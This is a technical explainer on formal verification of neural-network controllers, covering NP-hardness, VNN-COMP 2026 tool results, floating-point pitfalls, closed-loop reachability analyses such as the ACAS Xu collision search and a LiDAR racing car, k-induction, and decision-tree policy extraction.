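Each split adds pieces to check, so speed depends on checking many at once. Li and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of pieces simultaneously on a graphics processor.

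A verifier can split either the input ranges or the units. Splitting inputs works well for controllers with few inputs, but halving each of five input ranges three times already gives 32,768 pieces. For a network with thousands of inputs, it is usually better to split a unit into its "on" and "off" cases, as Reluplex does. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to a way to include these cases in the bound calculation. Splitting units also guarantees an eventual answer, at least in exact arithmetic, because there are finitely many units and only linear constraints remain once every unit is fixed. Splitting inputs has no such guarantee, because if the two scores tie at a single point, the program could keep splitting around that point forever.

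### Why the problem is NP-complete

Deciding whether a ReLU network violates a property of this kind is NP-complete. This means a proposed violation is easy to check, but a fast method for finding violations in every network would also give a fast method for thousands of other difficult problems. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Katz and colleagues proved the hardness in the Reluplex paper by translating a standard logic problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT problem has a list of true-or-false variables and a list of conditions such as "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_3$", and it asks whether any assignment of the variables meets all the conditions. The same idea works for a controller that chooses between braking and coasting. Let each variable be an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and let coasting always score 0. The score for braking is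 a sum with two kinds of terms:

- For each condition, a unit that equals 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. For the condition above, the unit is $\max(0,\, x_3 - x_1 - x_2)$.
- For each variable, $x - \max(0,\, 2x - 1)$. This is 0 when $x$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so it penalises inputs that are neither true nor false.

Because no term can be negative, braking ties with coasting only if every term is 0, which means the input is an assignment that meets every condition. Proving that braking always scores higher is the same as proving that no such assignment exists.

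Checking behaviour instead of values doesn't avoid this. A ranking of two scores is a bound on their difference. Conversely, a bound such as "this output stays below 5" is a ranking against an extra output that always equals 5. A fast general method for either kind of property would therefore also work for the other.

NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks of each size, so a particular network may be easy to verify. VNN-COMP 2026 includes 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, the largest of which have about 10^30 possible assignments. Four tools solved all 100, with a time limit of about 100 seconds per network.

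The difficulty also depends on how a network computes its scores, not just on what they are. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, takes a network and rewrites it so that more units can switch on and off, without changing any output. Two tools still solved all 120 problems, which include some of the original networks for comparison. PyRAT solved 78% of them, although it had solved every problem in the ACAS Xu benchmark. (Some of the Relusplitter networks are image classifiers, so the comparison isn't exact.)

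### Small regions and full ranges

Properties often concern a small region around one state, such as a robot's sensor readings plus or minus the expected noise. Most units then stay on or stay off throughout the region, so the network is almost linear there and the bounds are tight. If no unit can switch, a single calculation shows whether the property holds.

Many local proofs don't easily add up to a global one. Dividing the range of each of five inputs into 100 intervals gives 10 billion small regions. Proofs around 1,000 recorded states would cover only a ten-millionth of these regions, unless each proof covered many more than one.

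The competition results give an idea of how much the size of the region matters. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, computes linear bounds but never splits anything. On a benchmark of image classifiers with at least 575,000 parameters, it proved 21 properties about limited sets of images, while the best tools proved 25, though two of the three training methods for these networks were meant to make them easier to verify. In the control benchmark cersyve, the networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, but the properties cover the whole bounded state space. The best tools proved all six of the properties that hold, and SuperSimple proved none. On ACAS Xu, whose properties cover large regions of the input space, SuperSimple proved 54 of the 139 that hold.

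Some safety arguments require checking the network over the full range of states. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) derive their specification from a controller model already proved safe, as in the KeYmaera X example earlier. The network has to comply with the specification in every state where the model's proof applies. Checking local regions isn't enough, because the network could violate the specification in the gaps between them.

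Specifications that cover the full range of states can also be harder to express. A car's braking distance depends on the square of its speed, but standard network verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues therefore approximate curved constraints with linear ones, run an existing verifier on the linear problems, and use exact reasoning where the approximation produces a possible counterexample. Their method remains sound and complete for ReLU networks.

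### What current tools can solve

VNN-COMP gives each tool the same problems and time limits, on cloud computers of equal cost. In 2026, α,β-CROWN came first and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track. Four of the track's benchmarks come from control.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Problems | Time limit per problem | Tools that solved all | Next-best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
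| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 116 s | 3 | 98.9% |
| Safety certificates (cersyve) | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | About 90 s | 3 | 91.7% |
| Quadrotor stability | 6 | 275 | 80 | About 27 s | 2 | 11.2% |
| Aircraft taxiing | 4 | 203,000 | 60 | About 15 min | 9 | 90% |

(Except for ACAS Xu, the time limits are averages, calculated from each benchmark's total time budget.)

Verification tools have become much faster on the ACAS Xu problems. Five of the Reluplex checks timed out, and some of the original checks took days. Three tools have now solved all of these checks within two minutes each, and PyRAT took less than three seconds on each of the first 45 problems. Faster hardware explains some of the speedup, but SuperSimple still solved half the benchmark without a graphics processor or splitting.

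The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The taxiing network is by far the largest in the table, yet nine tools solved all of its problems. The quadrotor benchmark has the smallest network and 80 properties, but only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the 68 that hold. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed this benchmark, which may have helped their tool.

These control problems have few inputs, but the competition also includes 60 problems about image classifiers with thousands of inputs. The organisers chose many of these for their difficulty, and the best tool solved only 63%. A controller that steers from camera images is closer to these classifiers than to ACAS Xu. The taxiing network avoids large inputs by taking four numbers and generating the camera image itself, so a proof about it covers only the images that its generator can produce.

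A tool can be credited with solving a benchmark without proving that the property holds. SobolBox, one of the nine tools that solved the taxiing benchmark, samples the network and searches for its extreme outputs. If it finds no violation, it reports that the property holds. Its author describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound", though the competition gives them the same points as proofs.

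### Timeouts and loose bounds

A timeout is not evidence for or against the property. The image classifiers above came from a larger test in which α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties. It timed out on 2,994 of them, or 5%. For one network, it timed out on 14%.

Loose bounds are a common cause. Corsi and colleagues compared the true range of a network's output over a large region, estimated from ten million sampled inputs, with the range computed by Neurify, an older verifier. The true range was 0.0091 wide and Neurify's was 11, about 1,200 times as wide. Each layer adds some error and passes it on to the next, so the bounds can loosen quickly with depth. Splitting the region into smaller ones gives tighter bounds, but Corsi and colleagues note that nobody can know in advance how many splits a property will need.

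An engineer can sometimes get an answer by narrowing the precondition or retraining the network so that its scores are further apart. A longer time limit may help too, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially, so a verifier given ten times as long may decide only a few more properties.

### Errors in the verifier

A verifier is a complicated program, and a bug can make it certify a false property. VNN-COMP deducts 150 points for each incorrect result and awards 10 for a correct one. Even so, eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate had 955 such cases, which its developer attributes partly to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, and α,β-CROWN had one.

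False counterexamples are easy to catch because anyone can run the network on the state and check. A false proof goes unnoticed unless somebody finds a real counterexample. For most problems in the competition, nobody knows the right answer beforehand, so if every tool wrongly certified the same property, the organisers wouldn't notice. Two benchmarks address this risk: the 3-SAT problems, whose answers are known by construction, and SoundnessBench, which contains networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The one error by α,β-CROWN was on SoundnessBench.

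A better safeguard would be for the verifier to output a proof that a much simpler program could check. The organisers list this as a long-term goal for the competition. It may become more important as AI writes more of the verifiers. Two developers used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to create Vibecheck in two months, and it came second overall with no incorrect results. An independent proof checker would let people trust Vibecheck's answers even if nobody had read all its code.

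### Proofs about real numbers

Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, show how a proof about exact arithmetic can fail for the floating-point numbers that a controller uses. Their example is SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU:

$$\text{SoftSign}(x) = \frac{x}{1 + |x|}$$

In exact arithmetic, a larger input to the formula always gives a larger output. When the program computes the formula in 32-bit arithmetic, the output can fall slightly, from 0.9375 at an input of 15 to 0.93749994 at about 15.000003. A proof that the formula's output never falls as the input rises would therefore not apply to the program.

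The order of operations also matters, because rounding can make $(a + b) + c$ differ from $a + (b + c)$. The ONNX format doesn't fix this order, so the same network file can produce slightly different scores on two computers. When two actions have nearly equal scores, this difference can change which one the controller takes.

VNN-COMP's rules require a counterexample to satisfy the precondition exactly, but still give it full points if its outputs miss the violation by no more than 0.0001. In a benchmark of 50 adaptive cruise control problems, one tool proved 34 properties and two others reported counterexamples to 17. These add up to 51, so at least one property must have received both a proof and a counterexample, yet none of the tools lost points. The tolerance rule probably explains this.

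Another solution is to verify the program itself. Manino and colleagues assembled 912 problems written in C, ranging from single functions to whole networks, and ran eight general software verifiers on them. These tools analyse floating-point arithmetic as the computer performs it. With 15 minutes of processor time per problem, they gave the right answer in 11% of cases on average and a wrong one in 3%. The remaining cases ended in timeouts, memory failures, errors or "unknown".

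The results for controllers were worse. The benchmark includes 296 problems about networks trained by reinforcement learning for tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart and flying in formation. These networks have just two hidden layers, with 64 to 256 units each. CBMC solved 80 of these problems, and the other seven tools solved none. Across the whole benchmark, CBMC gave 371 correct answers and 121 wrong ones. In every wrong answer, it reported a fault that didn't exist. PeSCo declared ten faulty programs safe, which is a more dangerous mistake.

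ESBMC, which everyone on the team has helped develop, solved 162 problems without a wrong answer. In earlier versions, a faulty implementation of one of its algorithms had produced hundreds of wrong answers, and the bug went unnoticed until the developers released the first edition of this benchmark. The 2025 version solved 231 problems but got ten wrong. The 2026 version solved only 114, with no wrong answers.

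The gap between real and rounded arithmetic seldom affected counterexamples in this study. Manino and colleagues tested counterexamples that network verifiers had found for 208 problems on the C versions. At least one counterexample still worked for 206 of the 208 problems. They couldn't test the proofs this way, because running a program on individual inputs can't confirm that a property holds for all of them.

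A practical compromise is to prove that one action outscores another by some margin, rather than only that it scores higher. In the cart's tiny network, braking beats coasting by at least 0.2, while neighbouring 32-bit numbers between 2 and 4 are only about 0.0000002 apart, so a few rounding errors of that size can't reverse the ranking. In a network with thousands of operations, the errors can build up, so an engineer has to calculate a limit on the total error for the actual code and prove a margin larger than that limit.

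## Checking behaviour over time

A controller can make an acceptable decision at every step and still cause a collision. Katz and colleagues proved for 42 ACAS Xu networks that the aircraft always turns when an intruder is close ahead and approaching. A controller that alternately advised weak left and weak right turns every second would also have this property, but the turns would cancel out and the aircraft would fly almost straight at the intruder.

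To rule out such failures, a verifier has to follow the controller and the plant model together. Model checkers do this one state at a time, which works for up to a few million states. When the states are continuous, the verifier has to follow whole sets of them.

### Forward reachability

Forward reachability analysis starts with the set of all initial states. For each time step, it computes a set that contains every state the system could then be in:

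1. Bound the network's outputs over the current set, for example by bound propagation.
2. Put the states and the outputs through the plant model to get the possible next states.
3. Enclose these in a simple shape, such as a box with one range per variable.
4. Check whether the box overlaps the unsafe states. If it doesn't, use it as the current set for the next step.

If no box overlaps the unsafe states, the system is safe for the number of steps checked. An overlap is inconclusive, because each box is an over-approximation and may contain states that never occur. The next box also includes every state that could follow from them, so the error tends to grow.

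Suppose a new controller sets the cart's speed directly, in metres per second, to half its distance from the wall in metres. The cart starts between 4 and 6 m away. The distance then halves every second, so the cart never reaches the wall.

| Time | True distances | Computed distances | Computed speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 to 6 m | 4 to 6 m | 2 to 3 m/s |
| 1 s | 2 to 3 m | 1 to 4 m | 0.5 to 2 m/s |
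| 2 s | 1 to 1.5 m | −1 to 3.5 m | |

The verifier gets the 1 m in the second row by subtracting one second of travel at the highest speed from the shortest distance, although a cart at 4 m moves at only 2 m/s. After two seconds, the computed range extends past the wall, which is a false alarm. The true range halves in width every second, while the computed range gets 50% wider.

Splitting the starting range into four equal parts is enough to prove the first two seconds safe, but longer runs need more parts. The verifier can also keep a formula for the distance instead of a range. The distance after one second is $d - d/2 = d/2$, and after two seconds it is $d/4$, so the bounds are exact. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (*Closing the Loop*, 2026) call this symbolic reachability and the step-by-step version concrete reachability. The symbolic version takes more computation, since a formula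 for the fiftieth step contains the network 50 times. Their tool therefore uses concrete reachability by default and switches to symbolic reachability only where the check fails.

The shape used to enclose the set can also cause errors. Suppose the true set is a square with sides of 1 m, and every step turns it by 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around the turned square has sides of 1.41 m. The next step turns that box, and the box around it has sides of 2 m. After eight steps the true square is back where it started, but the computed box has sides of 16 m. This wrapping error is a particular problem for vehicles, because the set of possible states rotates as the vehicle changes heading. Some tools reduce the error by using shapes with slanted sides that can turn with the set.

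### Working backwards from a failure

Backward reachability starts with the unsafe states and computes which states could lead to them. If the search reaches an initial state, the system may be unsafe. If it finds no new states to add and hasn't reached an initial state, the system is safe.

The cart's earlier controller coasts when the wall is more than 3 m away and brakes otherwise. If the cart never exceeds 2 m/s, the backward search ends after one step. At 2 m/s the cart cannot avoid the wall from 1 m or closer, but to get that close at 2 m/s it would have to coast for a second from 3 m or closer, where the controller brakes instead. This proves the cart safe from every starting distance above 1 m, for any length of time. If the cart can also start at 3 m/s, the search never ends. It keeps finding earlier states, at 4 m, 7 m, 10 m and beyond, and the cart does crash from all of these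 distances.

Disturbances complicate the search, so *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes states that may reach a target from states that must reach it. If the cart's brakes sometimes slip, a cart 2 m from the wall at 2 m/s may hit the wall or stop in time. To prove that the system avoids a crash, the verifier needs to over-approximate the set of states that may crash and show that every initial state lies outside it. To prove that the system reaches a goal, the verifier needs to under-approximate the set of states that must reach the goal and show that every initial state lies inside it.

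Networks are hard to run backwards because many different inputs can give the same output. The FABRIC method first treats every state in the operating range as a possible predecessor and computes a box around the states that could reach the target. It then repeats this with the smaller box as the range, until the box barely shrinks. For the under-approximation, it picks a candidate box, runs forward analysis from it, and accepts the box only if all the resulting states are in the target.

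### Searching backwards from ACAS Xu collisions

ACAS Xu is meant to prevent collisions, but most work on its networks has examined single decisions. Bak and Tran (2022) checked the closed loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, and as far as they know, they were the first to do so while varying all the operating conditions.

The assumptions favour the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, and the sensors are perfect. The aircraft under control (the "ownship") also keeps a constant speed and follows each advisory exactly and immediately, turning at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The real system would have to cope with manoeuvring intruders, pilot delay and sensor noise, so safety under these assumptions is a minimum requirement.

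Every encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, which is outside the system's range. A collision means the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. The analysis checks for this once a second.

Bak and Tran changed the controller so that it rounds the relative position, heading and two speeds to a grid before running the network. This quantisation makes the advisory the same everywhere within a grid cell, so the program can find each cell's advisory by running the network once.

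The search divides the collision states into small sets and traces each one back in time:

1. Take a set of states and the advisory that led to it. For a fixed turn rate, the motion over one second is linear, so the program can reverse it exactly.
2. List the grid cells that overlap the resulting set of earlier states.
3. Run the network on each cell, once for each of the five advisories that could have come before, and keep the cells where it really gives the required advisory.
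4. If a remaining cell lies wholly outside the system's range, report a path to a collision. Otherwise, repeat from the remaining cells until there are none.

A coarse grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees divides the collision states into 4 position cells, 11 speed ranges for the ownship, 12 for the intruder and 240 headings. Combined with five possible last advisories and a vertical separation that is either constant or shrinking, this gives 1,267,200 partitions.

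On a server with 128 virtual processors, the search usually found a collision in less than a minute. These first collisions involved the rounded controller, but the aircraft also collided when Bak and Tran replayed the encounters using the original networks without rounding.

In one encounter, the system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the ownship is too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this. In a more worrying encounter, a faster intruder approaches from behind. The ownship is already moving away from the intruder's path, but the system turns it back into that path. Without the system, there would have been no collision. The usual measure of such systems compares the number of simulated collisions with and without them, so a system can score well even if it causes some collisions.

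A third encounter lasts 159 seconds. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right one. At that moment the intruder is directly behind the ownship, where the value of the angle to it jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran consider this jump in the network's input a likely cause.

Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so the team restricted the ownship to 1,000–1,200 feet per second. With a finer grid of 250 feet and 50 feet per second, the search ran out of predecessors in every case, which proved the quantised system safe at these speeds. It checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. A further search at speeds of 950–1,000 feet per second found a collision in the original system, with the ownship at 964 feet per second.

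The proof is much weaker evidence than the collisions. It applies to the rounded controller, so engineers would have to use the rounding in service for the proof to apply there. It covers only speeds around the speed of sound. It also relies on favourable assumptions, which make a proof of safety less useful, though they make the collisions more damning. The collisions concern an early prototype of the compressed networks, as the paper's title states, so they don't show that the original lookup table or later versions are unsafe.

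Random simulation missed the more extreme collisions that the backward search found. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million random encounters with constant vertical separation and another 150 million with shrinking separation. With constant separation, about 1,700 encounters ended in a collision, and the highest ownship speed among them was 452 feet per second, compared with 882 for the backward search. With shrinking separation, about 7 ended in a collision, and the highest ownship speed was 343 feet per second, compared with 964 for the search.

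The backward search was also faster than an earlier forward analysis of Horizontal CAS, a simpler relative of ACAS Xu. With the speeds of both aircraft fixed, the forward analysis took 227 processor-hours. At the same speeds, Bak and Tran's search proved the quantised ACAS Xu safe in 61 seconds on many processors, about two processor-hours in total, although the ACAS Xu networks are larger. The forward method, however, can allow for sensor errors and pilot delay.

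### Bounded model checking and k-induction

Bounded model checking doesn't compute sets of reachable states. It asks a solver for a single run of at most $k$ states that starts in an initial state and includes a bad one:

$$I(x_1) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k-1} T(x_i, x_{i+1}) \;\wedge\; \bigvee_{i=1}^{k} B(x_i)$$

Here $I$ means that a state is initial, $T$ that the second state can follow the first, and $B$ that a state is bad. Because the network decides which states can follow, the solver needs a copy of it for each step. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) note in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* that, for a network with $n$ units, checking $k$ steps raises the worst-case work from $2^n$ to $2^{kn}$.

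If the solver finds a run, that run is a counterexample, though it may be a false one if $T$ allows transitions that the real system cannot make. If the solver proves that no such run exists, the system is safe for the first $k$ states, but a longer run could still fail.

K-induction can remove this limit. It first uses bounded model checking to show that the first $k$ states of every run are good. It then checks whether $k$ good states in a row, starting from any state, can be followed by a bad one. If they can't, no run ever reaches a bad state.

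The slower cart above, which never exceeds 2 m/s, shows why $k$ matters. Suppose it starts at least 5 m from the wall. With $k = 1$, the solver finds a good state followed by a crash, because a cart 1 m from the wall at 2 m/s brakes too late. The proof fails even though the cart never reaches that state. With $k = 2$, the solver would need a good state before that one, and none exists, because the controller never coasts that close to the wall. The cart also can't crash in its first two states, so it never crashes.

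For liveness properties, the solver looks for $k$ consecutive states in which the required event never happens. If there is no such sequence, the event happens at least once in every $k$ consecutive states. Amir and colleagues alternate between bounded model checking and k-induction, raising $k$ until they find a counterexample, complete a proof or run out of time.

### Video streaming, job scheduling and congestion control

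Controllers for computer networks suit these methods because they are small and their inputs have clear meanings. Kazak, Barrett and colleagues introduced a tool called Verily in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* (2019) and tested it on three such controllers.

DeepRM assigns processors and memory to queued jobs. Verily proved that when the machines are idle and one large job is waiting, DeepRM schedules it. But Verily also found states in which DeepRM leaves five small jobs waiting although half the resources are free, and others in which it tries to schedule jobs when nothing is free. Each check took a few seconds. Some of the network's inputs exist only to help people visualise the system, and Kazak and colleagues found that certain values of these inputs could trigger bad decisions.

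The video streaming controller Pensieve also failed. When the buffer was nearly full and the recent high-definition downloads had been fast, it should have chosen high definition for the last piece of the video. Verily found many states in which it didn't, including 55 in which it chose the lowest quality. The solver couldn't handle the rule that download time multiplied by speed equals file size, so Kazak and colleagues ran 160 queries with fixed download times, which took about 100 minutes.

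Verily checked whether Custard, which controls how fast a computer sends data, could get stuck at a rate far below what the connection allows. It found no state in which Custard would leave the rate unchanged and then receive exactly the same state again. This doesn't rule out a longer cycle in which Custard alternates between two low rates.

Kazak and colleagues warn against reading too much into these failures, because some of the systems include hand-written rules that override the network and because more training might help.

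Eliyahu and colleagues' tool, whiRL, searches for longer runs and cycles. They tested it on the congestion controller Aurora, after replacing its activation functions with ReLUs and retraining it. Aurora should lower its sending rate when packet loss is heavy, but it doesn't always do so at once. It was harder to determine whether Aurora eventually does so. whiRL found no counterexample among runs of up to eight states. The checks took seconds for up to three states, minutes for four to six and hours for seven or eight, and the check for nine states had not finished after 24 hours.

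Eliyahu and colleagues also checked Pensieve over whole short videos. For each length from two to eight further pieces, they found a case in which it streamed every piece at the lowest quality despite fast downloads. It never chose higher qualities throughout when downloads were slow. They suspect that the reward function, which heavily penalises interruptions, is responsible. They also checked Aurora repeatedly during training. The properties that the finished controller satisfied already held after the first of seven training episodes. The others never held, so more training of the same kind might not have helped.

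Amir and colleagues added k-induction in whiRL 2.0. With $k = 5$, the tool proved in about 4.5 hours that Aurora eventually lowers its sending rate if heavy packet loss persists. The proof covers runs of any length, whereas the earlier tool had spent hours on eight states and could not prove the property.

They also proved in a few seconds, with $k = 2$, that Aurora eventually raises its rate when conditions stay excellent. Yet Eliyahu and colleagues had reported a counterexample to this property, in which Aurora keeps lowering its rate until it reaches the minimum. The two results can't both be right for the same network and property, so the teams probably used different networks or encoded the property differently.

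Amir and colleagues proved in about 20 minutes that Pensieve responds properly to slow downloads when the buffer is low. The requirement as worded is that Pensieve should lower the quality, but the formula only requires that the highest quality not have the top score, so a controller that always chose the second-highest would pass. The proof also assumes that recent pieces all took equally long to download.

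The result for DeepRM is more informative because it is a proof, whereas the earlier counterexamples could have been rare exceptions. When the queue is full of identical jobs, the network always ranks scheduling the second job above waiting, so DeepRM never waits in this situation, even when no machine is free.

### A racing car in a hallway

Verifying a controller that steers a vehicle requires a more detailed plant model than verifying one that sets a sending rate. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, trained networks to steer a small racing car through a hallway with a right-angle turn. The car finds the walls with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances along 1,081 rays, but the networks used only 21, 41 or 61 of those rays. Each network had two hidden layers, with 64 or 128 units per layer.

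The car starts anywhere in a 20 cm range and drives for seven seconds at up to about 2.4 m/s. The property to check is that the car never comes within 30 cm of a wall. The researchers used Verisig, a forward reachability tool, and split the starting range into pieces at most 5 mm wide to limit the over-approximation.

| Rays | Networks tested | Networks verified | Average time per piece |
|---|---|---|---|
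| 21 | 12 | 7 | 1 to 2.4 hours |
| 41 | 2 | 1, except for 2 of its 100 pieces | 3.3 hours |
| 61 | 2 | 0 | Did not finish |

The network accounted for only about 10% of the verification time, so a faster network verifier would hardly have helped. Most of the rest was spent on the plant model, especially the model of the LiDAR. Near the corner, small differences in the car's position determine which wall a ray hits, and the tool has to follow each possibility separately. Ivanov and colleagues say that the difficulty grows exponentially with the number of rays. When a ray is almost parallel to a wall, a slight uncertainty in the car's heading also produces a large uncertainty in the measured distance.

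The team then drove a real car with all 12 of the 21-ray networks, ten times each in two versions of the hallway. Reflective surfaces can make a ray miss a wall, so in one version the team covered most of them. They had trained half the networks with an algorithm called DDPG and half with a newer one, TD3.

| Networks | Safe runs, reflections covered | Safe runs, unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
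| 7 verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| 5 not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| 6 trained with DDPG | 54 of 60 | 22 of 60 |
| 6 trained with TD3 | 55 of 60 | 54 of 60 |

When the hallway matched the model, the networks that Verisig failed to verify did as well as the ones it verified. The trials therefore can't show that verified networks are safer, although Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour under these conditions. This doesn't count against the proofs. In the unmodified hallway, one verified network crashed in all ten runs and another in eight.

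The difficulty of proving a network safe was a better guide to how safely it drove in the hallway than whether the proof succeeded. Both of those networks had needed 2 mm pieces instead of 5 mm ones, because small differences in their inputs greatly changed the car's path. Every network that Verisig verified with 5 mm pieces was safe in nine of ten runs in the unmodified hallway.

Engineers can allow for some differences between the plant model and the real system. Akinwande and colleagues' model of a feedback system, in the *Closing the Loop* paper, includes a disturbance $\epsilon$ at each step:

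$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \big(F(x_t) + B\,u(x_t) + \epsilon\big)\,\delta$$

Here $u$ is the network's output, $B$ describes how $u$ acts on the state, $F$ is the rest of the plant's motion, and $\delta$ is the step length. A proof for every error $\epsilon$ in some range also covers a real system whose error stays within that range. A wider range makes the reachable sets larger and the proof harder.

This works for small errors such as a slightly worn tyre, but not for a reflected laser ray, which makes a nearby wall disappear from the sensor readings. Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the crashes in simulation by removing five rays near the corner. They tried to train a network that could cope with such faults, but none of their training methods produced one. A better model would therefore have revealed the danger, but they would still have had no safe controller to verify.

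### Dimensions, horizons and times in 2026

ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for tools that verify continuous systems, has had a category for neural network controllers since 2019. The category began with three tools and five problems, and in 2026 four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. The *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) describes speed-ups of up to ten times over the previous year.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande and colleagues, September 2026) introduced CLIPPER, which applies branch-and-bound to the whole feedback loop. CLIPPER copies the controller and the plant once for each time step and joins the copies into one graph. It bounds the curved functions in the plant model with flat surfaces, much as other verifiers bound a ReLU with straight lines, and propagates the bounds through the graph. If the result is inconclusive, it can split a unit in the controller or the range of a state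 variable at any time step. On two benchmarks, this splitting made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the initial states into the same number of pieces.

The team tested CLIPPER and five other tools on 12 problems from the 2025 competition. Eight of these have specifications that hold:

| Problem | State variables | Time steps | CLIPPER | Fastest other tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
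| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 10 s |
| Moving cart (TORA 1) | 4 | 20 | 0.7 s | 2 s |
| Aircraft attitude | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | 2.4 s |
| Simplified car (unicycle) | 4 | 50 | 79 s | 13 s |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 106 s | 7 s |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865 s | 265 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Not solved | Not solved |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | Not solved | Not solved |

These are the team's own runs on simplified versions of the problems, not official competition results. The original plants change continuously, but the simplified ones move in discrete steps, with the rate of change held constant during each step. A proof about a simplified plant therefore doesn't cover what the original does between steps or the approximation error.

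The number of variables explains only part of the difficulty. CLIPPER computed the reachable sets for an aeroplane with 12 variables over 20 steps in 15 seconds, although the aeroplane's specification was false. Spacecraft docking has only four variables, but no tool solved it. On the car and navigation problems, an established tool called CORA was faster than CLIPPER. Akinwande and colleagues attribute this to wrapping error, because CLIPPER reports its sets as axis-aligned boxes, while CORA uses slanted shapes that fit a turning vehicle better.

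Every proof in the table also covers at most 50 steps. This is enough for a manoeuvre with a definite end, but a cruise controller may run for hours.

Combining forward and backward analysis gives errors less time to build up. The FABRIC strategy, published in March 2026, runs forwards from the initial states and backwards from the goal or the unsafe states until the two meet. If the last forward set lies inside the set of states guaranteed to reach the goal, the system reaches the goal. A safety proof requires that no forward set contains an unsafe state and that the last one does not overlap the set of states that could reach an unsafe state. Backward steps take more computation, so most steps run forwards: 15 of 20 for the moving cart and 47 of 50 for the simplified car. Akinwande and colleagues report that this improves on forward analysis alone.

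Controllers with memory need different methods, because their decisions depend on past inputs as well as the current state. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) computes exact reachable sets in both directions for recurrent networks of this kind. Exact sets quickly become complicated, so a user can limit how many units the method treats exactly and accept looser bounds for the rest. The plant model in the paper is also a neural network that approximates the real plant, so an exact reachable set is exact only for that approximation. Someone still has to measure how far the real plant departs from it.

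## Simplifying the controller or the proof

A verifier that runs out of time returns no result, and more time may not help. An engineer who still wants a guarantee for every state can make the controller easier to analyse or change the argument so that the verifier has less to check. A simpler argument may cover less, and a simpler controller may perform worse. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) observe that the complexity that made learned robot policies useful also seems to limit how much confidence people can have in them.

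### Replacing the network with a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the state, such as "is the wall within 3 m?", in which every path ends in an action. All states that follow the same path get the same action. If each question compares one variable with a threshold, these states form a box, which a verifier can handle as a whole.

Trees are hard to train directly by reinforcement learning. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which trains a tree to imitate a network that already performs well:

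1. Run the network and record the states it visits and its action in each.
2. Weight each recorded state by the difference between the network's values for its chosen action and for the worst action.
3. Draw a training set in proportion to these weights and fit a tree to it with a standard algorithm.
4. Run the tree, label the states it visits with the actions the network would have taken, add them to the record and return to step 2.
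5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

Step 4 is necessary because a tree that makes a small mistake can end up in states the network never visited. The weights in step 2 make the tree most accurate where a wrong action loses the most value. For the cart at 2 m/s, the two actions' values differ by 89.9 at 3 m from the wall and by 0.19 at 4 m, so the state at 3 m would count about 470 times as much. Bastani and colleagues give an example in which a policy that makes the best choice in all but one state earns no reward, while a policy that makes the wrong choice almost everywhere earns nearly the maximum. On the video game Pong, VIPER got a perfect score with a tree of 769 nodes, while an earlier method without the weights needed 7,967.

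The strongest proof concerns a simplified Pong, in which a ball bounces around a screen and a paddle at the bottom has to return it. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves at least one unit vertically per step, so a ball that starts in the upper half should be back there within 40 steps. Bastani and colleagues used the constraint solver Z3 to search for a run in which the ball doesn't return in time. If no such run exists, each return to the upper half guarantees another within 40 steps, so the paddle never misses.

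The first check failed. The tree had only 31 nodes and had played perfectly in tests, but when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could oscillate and miss it. The team found they could fix this either by adding a question at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in that region or by lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. With either change the proof succeeded, and each check took less than five seconds. The original network didn't fail on this counterexample, but the team had no way to tell whether it failed on others.

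The results are weaker for cart-pole, a task in which the controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. A decision tree with a single question got a perfect score. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up, but only for the first ten steps of a 200-step run and under a linear approximation of the physics.

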